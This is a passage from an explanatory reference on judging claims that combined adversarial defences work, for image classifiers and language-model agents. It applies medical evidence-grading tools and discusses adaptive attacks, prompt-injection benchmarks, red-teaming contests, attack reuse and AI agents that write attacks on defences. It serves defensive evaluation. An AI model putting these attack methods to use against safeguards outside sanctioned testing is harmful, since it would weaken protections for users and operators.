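A meta-analysis avoids some of these problems by pooling effect sizes, but it can't correct flaws in the studies it includes. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines bias as a systematic deviation from the true effect. Risk of bias is the possibility that flaws in a study's design or conduct have caused such a deviation. Pooling more studies reduces random error but doesn't reduce bias that the studies share.

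In a review of steroids for patients in hospital with pneumonia, the steroids shortened the stay by an average of 4.41 days in six trials with a high risk of bias, but by 1.00 day in three trials with a low risk. The reviewers relied on those three. But a flawed study can still be right. In a review of colostrum for premature babies, trials with high and low risks of bias gave similar results, so the reviewers used them all.

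Publication bias arises when a study's result affects whether it gets published. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA judged 38 of them positive and 36 negative or questionable. Researchers published 37 of the positive trials but only 14 of the others, and presented 11 of those 14 as positive. In the journals, 48 of 51 trials (94%) therefore appeared positive, when the true share was 38 of 74 (51%).

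A researcher whose new defence fails its first test has little to publish, so the failure may go unreported. A defence may also look unbroken because the person who broke it never published the attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) observe in *AutoAdvExBench* that researchers usually do not regard breaking one defence as a contribution, so published attack papers tend to break many at once. Both kinds of missing result make defences look better than they are, whereas unpublished failed attacks make them look worse than they are.

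Heterogeneity means that the studies' results differ by more than chance would explain. McKenzie and Brennan warn that an average can then mislead, particularly if some effects are beneficial and others harmful. For example, adding k-Winners-Take-All to adversarial training removed almost all the robustness that adversarial training provides, while adding mixup inference left it about the same. The average of those two results would describe neither and would poorly predict how a third combination performs.

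### PRISMA, AMSTAR 2 and GRADE

Medical researchers use separate tools to check how a review team reported its work, how well the team did it, and how much confidence the evidence deserves.

PRISMA 2020 is a checklist of 27 items that a systematic review should report, including the full search strategy, the date of the last search and the method for assessing risk of bias. Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, say that nobody should use the checklist to assess the quality of a review. The medical-review organisation Cochrane gives the reason in its handbook: "good reporting cannot improve poor conduct". Shayea and colleagues followed PRISMA in their review of defences, which lets readers trace how they chose their papers but does not show that the attacks in those papers were strong.

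AMSTAR 2 is a tool for judging how well a team carried out a review. Its users answer 16 questions, and seven of the areas covered are critical:

- a written protocol from before the review began
- an adequate literature search
- reasons for excluding individual studies
- an assessment of the risk of bias in each study
- suitable methods for pooling results
- attention to that risk of bias when interpreting the results
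- an investigation of publication bias

In *AMSTAR 2*, Shea, Reeves and colleagues (2017) suggest four levels of confidence in a review. One critical flaw lowers confidence to "low", and more than one lowers it to "critically low". If the review team gives no information on a question, the answer counts as "no". Shea and colleagues advise against combining the answers into a total score, because a good score can hide a critical weakness.

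GRADE is a system for rating the certainty of a body of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and non-randomised studies start at low. *Assigning GRADE Levels To An Overview Of Reviews Using General Principles* (Dullea, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists the five areas in which reviewers then look for problems. GRADE is a system for health care, so the right-hand column of the table is an adaptation.

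| Reason for lowering certainty | What it means | What it could mean for defences |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Flaws in the studies may push the result one way | Static attacks, too few steps or tries, a component left out of the attack |
| Inconsistency | Results differ and nothing credible explains why | One combination helps and a similar one does harm |
| Indirectness | The studies address a somewhat different question | Handwritten digits instead of photographs, or an undefended baseline instead of the best single defence |
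| Imprecision | The plausible range includes effects that would change the decision | A small gain measured on 100 images |
| Publication bias | Some results are missing because of what they showed | Failed defences and single breaks that nobody published |

Under *Core GRADE 2* (Guyatt, 2025), reviewers lower the rating for imprecision if the 95% confidence interval crosses the smallest benefit or harm that would matter. Under *Core GRADE 3* (Guyatt, 2025), reviewers who find inconsistent results first look for a subgroup that credibly explains the differences. In defence studies, attack strength is an obvious possible explanation.

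Under GRADE, reviewers may also raise the certainty rating of a well-conducted non-randomised study if it finds that a treatment at least halves or doubles a risk, since hidden differences between the patients seldom explain so large an effect. This rule does not carry over to defences, because a weak attack can produce an apparent gain of almost any size.

### What changes when the subject is a defence

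Errors in a medical trial can go in either direction. In a robustness test, the error from a weak attack always goes the same way. Let r be the true robust accuracy on a set of images, and let bᵢ be the share of images that attack i failed to break although a better attack within the threat model could have broken them. Test i then measures

uᵢ = r + bᵢ, with bᵢ ≥ 0

The average of many test results equals the defence's true accuracy under attack plus the average bias of the tests, so adding more tests of the same quality does not bring it closer to the true accuracy. Suppose ten teams test one defence with similar weak attacks, each on 1,000 images, and find about 70% accuracy. The pooled figure has a margin of error of only 0.9 percentage points, but the true accuracy could still be 35%, or zero. If the teams used the same images and the same threat model, the lowest figure is a better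 guide than the average.

A claim about combining defences concerns a gain, which is the difference between two such measurements:

measured gain = true gain + (b for the combination − b for the single defence)

Although each accuracy is an upper bound, the difference between them is neither an upper nor a lower bound. The measured gain is too high if the attack suits the single defence better than the combination. This is likely when the attack is older than the combination, because its designers could not have accounted for the new components. One defence that Croce and colleagues tested appeared to be about 3 points more accurate than the classifier inside it, but under a better attack it was more than 5 points less accurate.

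The studies in a review also depend on one another. All 17 defences against faint image changes in the survey by Chattopadhyay and colleagues faced the fast gradient sign method, and many defence papers use the same few image collections. If the errors of n studies have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent studies. With twelve studies and a correlation of 0.5 (a number chosen only for illustration), that is about 1.8 studies. Even a thousand such papers would be worth less than two independent ones. The defences can overlap as well. Carlini, Rando and colleagues found dozens of variants of adversarial training that differ in how developers train the network but make no difference to someone evaluating it. They therefore included only one or a few in their collection, since an attack on one would probably work on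 the others. A reviewer who counts every variant as a separate success is counting much the same result many times.

A single valid break can outweigh a long list of passed tests. A medical review would average one disappointing trial with the other eleven. But if an attack within the threat model reduces a defence to 5% accuracy on a set of images, its robust accuracy on those images is at most 5%, however many earlier attacks it withstood. The break also gives readers a reason to distrust other papers that relied on the test that missed the weakness, though it does not show that a differently built combination would fail.

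Results can also become outdated when better attacks appear. A figure of 70% is still a correct record of what an old attack achieved, but it is no longer a sensible estimate of robustness. The date of the last serious attack on a defence therefore matters more than the date of the paper that introduced the defence. PRISMA requires reviews to report their search date, which is useful because a review published in 2025 could rely on a search from 2023 and miss two years of attacks.

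Results may become outdated sooner if attacks become easier to produce. Carlini, Rando and colleagues gave language-model agents the papers and code for published defences and had them write attacks. In early 2025, the best agent succeeded 21% of the time on the original research code. Newer models will probably do better. A correct proof of robustness does not become outdated in this way, because it covers every attack within its bound.

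### Twelve invented papers

Suppose a review covers twelve papers on combined defences for image classifiers. The papers and their numbers are invented. Each paper reports that a combination has higher robust accuracy than its best single component. McKenzie and Brennan recommend grouping studies in a table by a characteristic that matters for interpreting them, which here is the kind of test.

| Test | Papers | Average gain reported by the inventors | Gain in a later independent test |
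|---|---|---|---|
| Static attacks only | 9 | 20 points | Not tested |
| Adaptive attacks by the inventors | 2 | 7 points | Not tested |
| Re-evaluated by other researchers | 1 | 18 points | 3 points |

The vote count is unanimous, with all twelve papers reporting a gain from combining defences. If combining defences had no effect and each result were equally likely to go either way, the chance of twelve gains in twelve independent papers would be 1 in 4,096. This is strong evidence against luck but no evidence against bias, because nine weak tests can all exaggerate the gain.

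The re-evaluation, the most informative result in the table, also leaves the count at twelve to nil, because a gain of 3 points is still a gain. It lowers the average only slightly, from 17.7 to 16.4 points, even though the one gain that outsiders checked shrank by five-sixths.

A reviewer grading the evidence first has to decide which claim to grade. The evidence may be quite good for the claim that these combinations do better against the static attacks in the nine papers. But most people choosing a combined defence want to know whether it will help against an attacker who understands it, and the nine papers have a high risk of bias for that claim. Guyatt and colleagues suggest that high-risk studies dominate a body of evidence when they carry more than 65% of the weight, or at least 55% under a looser threshold. If the twelve papers have equal weight, the nine carry 75%.

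For defences, it would be a mistake to follow their usual advice, which would be to pool all twelve results and lower the certainty. Pooling makes sense when the better studies are too few to give a precise answer, but adding the other nine figures would probably make the answer more precise but also too high. The three better-tested papers, with gains of 3 to about 7 points, are a better starting point. Even the two middle papers deserve caution, because nearly all of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues weakened had passed adaptive tests by their inventors.

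Suppose the reviewer starts at high certainty because each paper compares two systems in a controlled experiment. Weak attacks lower the rating to moderate, and imprecision then lowers it to low. For example, if the re-evaluation tested each system on a separate set of 1,000 images and both scored about 50%, the 3-point gain has a margin of error of more than 4 points, so there may be no gain.

The reviewer should not lower the rating again for inconsistency, because the kind of test explains much of the difference between 20 points and 3, or for indirectness, because the rating already accounts for the static attacks. A reviewer who strongly suspects publication bias could lower the rating to very low. Gains in all twelve papers look suspicious, but they don't prove that other papers are missing. Another reviewer might reasonably choose a rating one level higher or lower, but the steps show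 where the two disagree.

The vote count would justify this sentence:

> All twelve studies found that a combined defence was more robust than its best single component.

The graded reading would justify a longer one:

Combined defences did better in all twelve studies, but nine of the studies used only static attacks. Other researchers re-tested only one of the gains, and it fell from 18 points to 3. It is therefore uncertain whether combining defences helps against an attacker who knows the system (low certainty).

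Both sentences are true. A reader could easily turn the first into "combined defences are broadly effective", which the second makes much harder.

Real survey entries can change in the same way. Chattopadhyay and colleagues report impressive figures for MagNet, a combined defence, and for defensive distillation, a single one. A vote count would record both as successes, whereas a graded reading would record that later attacks undermined both claims. The survey attributes distillation's success to gradients that became 10³⁰ times smaller, which is a warning sign of gradient masking. These two examples were chosen because they have been re-evaluated, so they don't show how many of the survey's other entries would change.

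### Maps and verdicts

People who write surveys could fairly object that most surveys describe a field and don't assess whether its methods work. A survey can tell a newcomer which kinds of defence exist and how they are supposed to work without judging each one. Medical researchers make a similar distinction. A scoping review charts the research on a topic, and Page and colleagues point its writers to additional reporting guidance for such reviews. Shea and colleagues did not design AMSTAR 2 for the special requirements of scoping reviews, so it would be unfair to rate a survey "critically low" for not assessing defences it only set out to describe.

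People who write reviews also can't be expected to re-test every defence they describe. Carlini, Rando and colleagues identified 211 papers with distinct defences and public code, but could reproduce only 46 of them. Most of the others did not run after a few hours of work, usually because of outdated software or missing instructions. The researchers stress that these failures do not mean the papers were wrong.

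The objection holds as long as the survey only describes the field. But Chattopadhyay and colleagues also say they want to guide practitioners in selecting and deploying defences. Someone choosing a defence for a car's camera needs to know whether it works, and a table of the inventors' best figures is not enough to show that. Any survey that concludes that combined defences are broadly effective also needs more evidence than those figures, because it is judging how well the defences work.

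From published results, a careful review can support claims such as these:

- Researchers have tried certain combinations, and the search found no tests of certain others.
- Certain failures recur, such as hidden gradients or attacks that leave out a component.
- A named defence reached a stated accuracy against named attacks, within a stated budget.
- A particular defence does not have the robustness its inventors claimed, because a valid attack broke it.

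Other claims need more than a collection of published scores:

- Combined defences in general will resist attackers who know how they work.
- One defence is more robust than another, when the two faced different attacks.
- A defence is secure because the search found no successful attack on it.
- A new combination has a 90% chance of working because nine out of ten published ones reported success.

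## What a reliable robustness claim would require

Developers who claim that a combined defence resists informed attackers should have run a test that could have proved them wrong, and other people should be able to repeat it. This involves nine requirements:

1. a threat model fixed before testing starts
2. a standard attack suite, as a minimum
3. an adaptive attack on the complete system
4. results at several levels of attacker effort
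5. tests of each component alone, and of the system without it
6. a measurement of the cost to harmless use
7. released code, or access for other researchers
8. testers who are independent of the inventors
9. new tests after changes

A team with an early prototype could reasonably run only the standard suite, as long as it claims no more than the suite can show.

### Fixing the threat model first

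Developers who write the threat model after seeing the results can exclude every attack that worked. If a filter fails on long messages, for example, they can say they only meant it for short ones.

The purpose of the defence should also shape the threat model, and different purposes can need very different tests. Carlini and colleagues contrast a spam detector, whose attackers may have no direct access to the model, with a self-driving car's vision system, where researchers want to know the worst that could happen.

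*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) gives a fairly complete threat model for agents that browse the web on a user's behalf. The attacker controls a pop-up and the appearance of some pages, but can't change the user's task, the agent or the defence. The attacker knows the defence's inputs, prompts and decision rules, but not its weights or gradients. The attacker can try an attack on the defended agent and see how it responds, for up to 10 rounds.

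With this much detail, readers can also see where the test may be too easy. For instance, the attacker starts over on each page, while a real attacker would probably reuse whatever worked on the last one.

A threat model takes almost no effort to write, but it narrows the claim, sometimes so much that the claim no longer covers the attackers a customer is worried about.

### Attacking the complete system

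A standard suite takes little effort to run because other people have already written the attacks. AutoAttack is one such suite for image classifiers. For language-model agents, *AutoDojo* (2026) introduces a program that writes prompt injections for a particular agent and defence, using only whether each attempt succeeded as feedback. Even with few queries, the program achieved higher success rates than fixed attacks against many defences that had looked strong.

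Defences worked best when the user's request specified exactly what the agent should do, and much less well when it left decisions to text that an attacker could influence. A benchmark of precise requests could therefore make a defence look safer than it would be in an office where people write "deal with this email".

A suite can also add very little. *APEX* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents, reports that AutoDojo barely improved on the original attacks in one setting, and therefore leaves that setting out of its adaptive results. Leaving it out is sensible because it was not a strong test, and disclosing the reason lets other researchers try stronger attacks.

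The adaptive attack is harder to produce because someone has to design it for the defence. Carlini and colleagues want developers to look for every attack that might defeat their defence and show that it fails. An attack on a combined defence can still be simple. Tramèr and colleagues found that complex defences often depend on one or two important components, and that a simple attack on those can be stronger than an elaborate attack on everything. But an attack should count as a success only if it gets past the complete system.

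Testing robustness reliably mainly takes the time of skilled people, and a written plan helps them use it well. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) sets out such a plan for defences that check an agent's actions against a policy. In this plan, the attacker knows the policy and may also try to forge the labels that show where text came from, or persuade the user to approve a harmful action.

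The plan also specifies how to interpret the results, because developers who have written this down in advance will find it harder to explain away a bad one. If strong attacks almost never succeed, these defences are meaningfully better than earlier ones, but if the defences fail as the earlier ones did, the published figures did not measure security.

### Measuring effort, components and side effects

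A single attack success rate applies only to a particular number of attempts. The Schneier on Security blog post *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time with one attempt and 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the rate was only 2.0% within 15 attempts.

If fifteen attempts were independent and the targets equally hard, at least one attempt would have succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 38% of the time, roughly twice the measured rate. Jain and colleagues, however, measured a higher success rate than independence would predict. No formula can replace measurement, so developers should publish a curve of attack success against effort, which could be counted in tries, computing time or hours of human work. Testing should continue until the curve levels off or the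 testers run out of money. This takes longer and doesn't give developers a single favourable number to quote.

Developers also need to find out which components make the system robust. The system in this invented example has three filters, and each figure comes from an attack designed for the version being tested.

| Filters in use | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| A alone | 20% |
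| B alone | 20% |
| C alone | 55% |
| A, B and C | 18% |
| B and C (A removed) | 19% |
| A and C (B removed) | 19% |
| A and B (C removed) | 19% |

Tests of single filters show that A and B each provide nearly all the protection, while C does very little. Removing any one filter makes almost no difference because A and B largely duplicate each other. The combination is only two points better than A or B alone, so the operator could probably keep only A or B.

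Testing a six-part system this way takes 14 tests: one with no defence, six with a single component, six with one component missing, and one with all six components. Testing every possible combination would take 64. Even 14 tests are a lot of work if each needs its own adaptive attack, but reusing one attack throughout could make some versions look stronger than they are.

Developers should measure how well the system performs legitimate tasks when it is under attack as well as when it is not. *APEX* reports that a rival defence, StackOne, rejected more of the agent's work under adaptive attacks. This lowered the attack success rate, but the agent also completed fewer legitimate tasks. That might be enough for an attacker who only wanted to disrupt the agent.

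Some side effects don't appear in a false positive rate. The plan for testing action checks also includes recording how often the system asks the user for approval and how much extra work the checks add. Users who have to approve dozens of actions a day may stop reading the requests.

A false positive rate that sounds low can also overwhelm the people who review alerts. Suppose 100 of a million requests are attacks, and a filter catches 95 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Reviewers then get about 10,000 false alarms, and fewer than one in 100 flagged requests is an attack.

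### Letting other people check the claim, and checking it again

Released code lets other people attack the defence the developers actually built, but only if it still runs. In tests by Carlini, Rando and colleagues, no language model successfully attacked any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The models kept calling functions that didn't exist in that version. Developers can reduce this problem by publishing the software environment along with the code. A company may not want to publish a commercial product, but it can give outside researchers private access.

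Independent testing matters because people who have spent months building a defence are badly placed to attack it. Carlini and colleagues tell inventors to "completely switch their frame of mind" once the defence is finished and try as hard as they can to show that it doesn't work. Outsiders don't have to make that switch, but they cost money, and a company that pays its testers can influence what they publish. A contract that lets testers publish whatever they find would remove much of that influence.

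All this evidence applies only to the version that the testers attacked. It goes out of date especially quickly for combined defences because they have more parts to update. If a system has six components and each changes twice a year, the system changes twelve times a year.

A change to a defence can be a large improvement. *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied Tensor Trust, an online game in which players protected virtual bank accounts with written instructions to a language model. Players could also attack each other's accounts and read every attack on their own accounts. Chen and colleagues grouped near-copies of an attack into families and examined what happened after a family first broke into an account.

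In 218 cases, attacks from the same family hit the account both before and after the owner changed the defence. Their success rate fell from 54% to 24%. If each case counts equally, however many attacks it involved, the rate fell from 75% to 40%. The rate against other players over the same periods fell only from 30% to 28%, so the attacks had not simply become less effective.

The benefit of the change depended on how closely later attacks resembled the one that had worked. The table shows how much their success fell relative to attacks on other players.

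| Later attacks counted | Fall in success rate |
|---|---|
| Exactly the same text | 47.4 points |
| Very similar text | 37.8 points |
| Similar text (the study's main definition) | 24.5 points |
| Loosely similar text | 16.5 points |

The rows draw on different sets of cases and have wide, overlapping margins of error. But one would expect this pattern if players had partly fixed the weakness and partly just blocked the wording they had seen. A developer who patches a defence and then replays the old attack could therefore greatly overestimate the improvement. Replaying the old attack is a useful check that the patch works, but someone also needs to search for new attacks.

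The study can't show how well the changed defences would work against new families. Players also chose when to change a defence, and all the models dated from 2023. Even with the improvement, nearly a quarter of the later attacks in those 218 cases succeeded.

Testing everything after every update would be too expensive for most developers. After small changes, they could run the standard suite and repeat attacks that have succeeded before. They could save the full adaptive test for a new model, a new component or a new rule for combining components.

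### What a certificate guarantees

A certified defence has a proven guarantee, which does not depend on how strong the attacks used to test it were. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves such a guarantee for randomised smoothing, which can run any image classifier on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label.

Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, pA the probability that a noisy copy gets the most common label, and pB the probability of the runner-up. The label cannot change as long as the attacker's change has an ℓ2 length below

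r = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is about −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula has a geometric explanation. Changing an image moves its whole cloud of noisy copies. The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary between two labels, at right angles to the direction of movement. If 90% of the copies are on the correct side, the centre of the cloud is 1.28 standard deviations from the boundary, or 1.28 × 0.5 = 0.64. Any shorter move leaves the centre, and therefore most of the copies, on the correct side.

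The developer can't compute pA exactly. The algorithms in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* estimate it by sampling, so the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, and the developer can choose how small. *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) describes a simpler, slightly looser version of the formula that replaces pB with 1 − pA, so the developer needs only one probability.

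The number of samples also limits the radius. Suppose the developer accepts a 0.1% chance of error and σ is still 0.5. If 1,000 noisy copies all get the same label, the developer can certify a radius of about 1.2. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius rises only to about 1.9, and the computation is a hundred times greater.

The guarantee covers a fairly small change. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for changes with an ℓ2 length below 0.5. An attacker could change one colour value by half its range, but a change of the same length spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels moves each value by only about a third of the smallest step in an 8-bit file. A certificate of this size does not cover the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8 steps, let alone a rotated image or a sticker. Adding more noise can extend the certified radius, but it also makes images harder to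 classify.

A certificate also applies only to the part of the system that the proof covers, so whether a combined defence is certified can depend on the order of its components. If developers clean each noisy copy of an image before classifying it, the proof still holds, because it allows any classifier, including one with a cleaning step. If they clean the image before adding the noise, the proof no longer covers the original image, because the cleaning step might turn a tiny change by the attacker into a large one.

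The method does not apply directly to chatbots, because a prompt is not a list of numbers to which a developer can add Gaussian noise.

### What competitions add

When no proof is available, human contestants can be some of the best attackers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, worked with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and several AI developers to analyse a public contest that Gray Swan hosted. According to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model.

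This result shows that none of the 13 models was immune, but it is a poor way to rank them. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always safer.

The contest also showed that some attacks worked on many models. Attacks that beat the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. Researchers who build a test collection should therefore gather attacks that beat the most robust models they can find, because a collection made against weak models may contain very few attacks that work on strong ones.

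If every attempt against one of the models had failed, that would have been strong evidence of robustness, but not proof. The contest averaged about 19,000 attempts per model. If 19,000 independent attempts all failed, a standard statistical rule would put the success rate of similar attempts below about 0.016%. An attacker who made 100,000 such attempts could still succeed up to 16 times on average.

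The contest compared models, so it does not show whether combining defences helps. To test that, organisers could randomly assign contestants to attack either the combination or its best component, with the same prize for success. They would have to pay for contestants' time, and they can't easily repeat a contest after every software update.

### Automated attackers

Automation could make repeated adaptive tests practical. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues ruled out automating them, but language-model agents can now read a defence's code and write an attack for it.

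*AutoAdvExBench* measures how well AI agents can break adversarial defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues took 51 working implementations from the papers they could reproduce and added 24 simplified defences from a self-study course. For each defence, an agent gets the code, 1,000 images and a limit on how much it can change each image, and must return altered versions. The attack succeeds if it cuts the classifier's accuracy to below half its clean accuracy.

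The table combines results from early 2025 with those that Carlini, Rando and colleagues published at ICML that July.

| Attacker | Original research code | Course exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 13% | 75% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 30% | 79% |
| Best ensemble of agents | 37% | 87% |

Many newer models have appeared since, so these figures probably underestimate what agents can do now. The choice of test also matters, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Opus 4 look almost equally capable on the exercises, but Opus 4 broke more than twice as many defences in their original code.

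When an agent fails, the reason may have nothing to do with the defence. Carlini, Rando and colleagues recorded how far Claude 3.7 Sonnet got with the 51 research implementations:

| Stage | Defences |
|---|---|
| Ran the defence in a usable form | 31 |
| Computed a gradient through it | 22 |
| Made a one-step attack work | 13 |
| Made a many-step attack work | 11 |

Of the 40 failures, 29 happened before the agent had a gradient to follow. Most were therefore programming failures, so messy code could make a weak defence look strong. Developers who report that an AI agent could not break their defence should also report how far the agent got.

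Each defence still needs its own attack, as the 2020 view held, but these successes make it less clear that a person has to design that attack. Researchers had already published successful attacks on some of the benchmark's defences, so part of the agents' success could come from memory. Carlini, Rando and colleagues doubt this, because giving an agent the relevant attack paper did not help much.

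AI agents can also improve the standard attacks. In *Claudini*, Panfilov, Romov and colleagues had an AI agent repeatedly modify existing attack programs. The new programs succeeded up to 40% of the time on a set of dangerous requests to one safeguard model, compared with at most 10% for existing methods. *Claudini* also reports that tuning the settings of existing attacks can make them substantially stronger. An attack suite that was a fair minimum two years ago may therefore be too weak now.

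In the early 2025 tests, an agent's attack cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence, so a developer could afford to run one after every update. But people outperformed automated attacks in the contest run by Nasr and colleagues, so developers should not replace human testers with agents.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

The ladder below is this reference's own synthesis, not a published standard. It limits the claims someone can make from the evidence, whereas GRADE rates the evidence itself. X stands for a measured number.

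| Evidence | Strongest wording it permits |
|---|---|
| A plausible argument, or a description in a survey | "Combining these defences may make attacks harder." |
| Static attacks | "The combination stopped X% of these stored attacks." |
| A standard suite run on the complete system | "Robust accuracy was at most X% within this budget." |
| Adaptive attacks by the inventors, with each component tested | "In our own adaptive tests, the combination did X points better than its best component." |
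| Independent adaptive attacks by people and programs, at several levels of effort | "Outside attackers who knew the design succeeded X% of the time with this much effort." |
| Several such independent tests, covering varied combinations, data and models, with all failures reported | "Combinations of this kind usually protect better than their best component against informed attackers, in settings like these." |
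| A mathematical proof | "No change within this bound alters the label on X% of these inputs." |

The proof is at the bottom because it is a different kind of evidence. It is stronger than any test, but it may cover only tiny changes to one kind of input, so its position doesn't mean that it supports the broadest claim.

For the six-part combination that Luo and Han tested, the ladder supports this wording: "The combination cut the success of five published attacks by an average of 97.4% on two older models." That result is impressive and useful to an operator. Calling the combination "broadly effective" would require the evidence described in the second-to-last row, and a successful attack can force developers to weaken their claim at any time.

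### Weak attackers and the value of raising costs

Operators could reasonably object that these requirements assume the wrong attacker. Few people who misuse a chatbot have a computing cluster or a background in machine learning. If a second filter makes most of them give up, it has prevented harm, even if an expert could get past it in an afternoon.

Adaptive tests often do not address the claim that a defence deters casual attackers. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence worked, not how hard it was to break. The high success rates of their attacks therefore do not refute that claim.

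Researchers have had a similar debate about altered images. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) accept that critics had reason to ask "so what?", since simpler tricks such as stickers often achieve the same thing. But they then used a basic technique from 2016 to make commercial chatbots misread images, which they altered using publicly available models, without access to the chatbots' internals. In hundreds of attacks that disguised a person's identity or hid sexual content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models. This shows that an attacker no longer needs much skill or access to make these chatbots misread images, though not that criminals are doing so.

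Weak attackers can also copy strong ones. When an attack broke a Tensor Trust player's defence, the player reused it within a week 10.0% of the time, compared with 0.03% for similar attacks that were circulating but had never reached the player. Attacks that players had received before first using them succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for attacks they were the first to use. The received attacks made up 8.9% of attacks but 23.2% of successful hijacks.

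A defence raises an attacker's costs less when a successful prompt can be reused. Suppose each try costs $1 and succeeds 5% of the time, so a success costs $20 on average. A second filter that lowers the success rate to 0.5% raises this to $200, which would deter someone who stands to gain $100 but not someone who stands to gain $10,000. But if one successful prompt works on 50 accounts, the cost falls to $4 per account, and the attack is worthwhile for almost anyone.

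The objection is therefore a good argument for a narrower claim, which an operator could state like this:

> Over six months, the combination allowed X% fewer successful attacks by ordinary users than the best single filter, and wrongly blocked Y% of harmless requests.

An operator can test this claim by randomly giving some accounts the combination and others the best single filter. Recent attacks from the operator's own logs are also useful, because the claim is about people who reuse known attacks. The operator should count successful attacks, including those found by checking a sample of unblocked requests, because a count of blocked prompts would miss the attacks that got through. The test also has to run long enough for attackers to react.

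Even this experiment can mislead if attackers move from the better-protected accounts to the others, because the combination will then appear to have prevented attacks that it only diverted. Operators can check for this by comparing the total number of successful attacks before and after the experiment began, although other things may have changed in the meantime.

The narrower claim is enough for an operator who wants less spam or fewer abusive messages, but not where one successful attack would be disastrous, because the attackers who remain are the most capable and determined.
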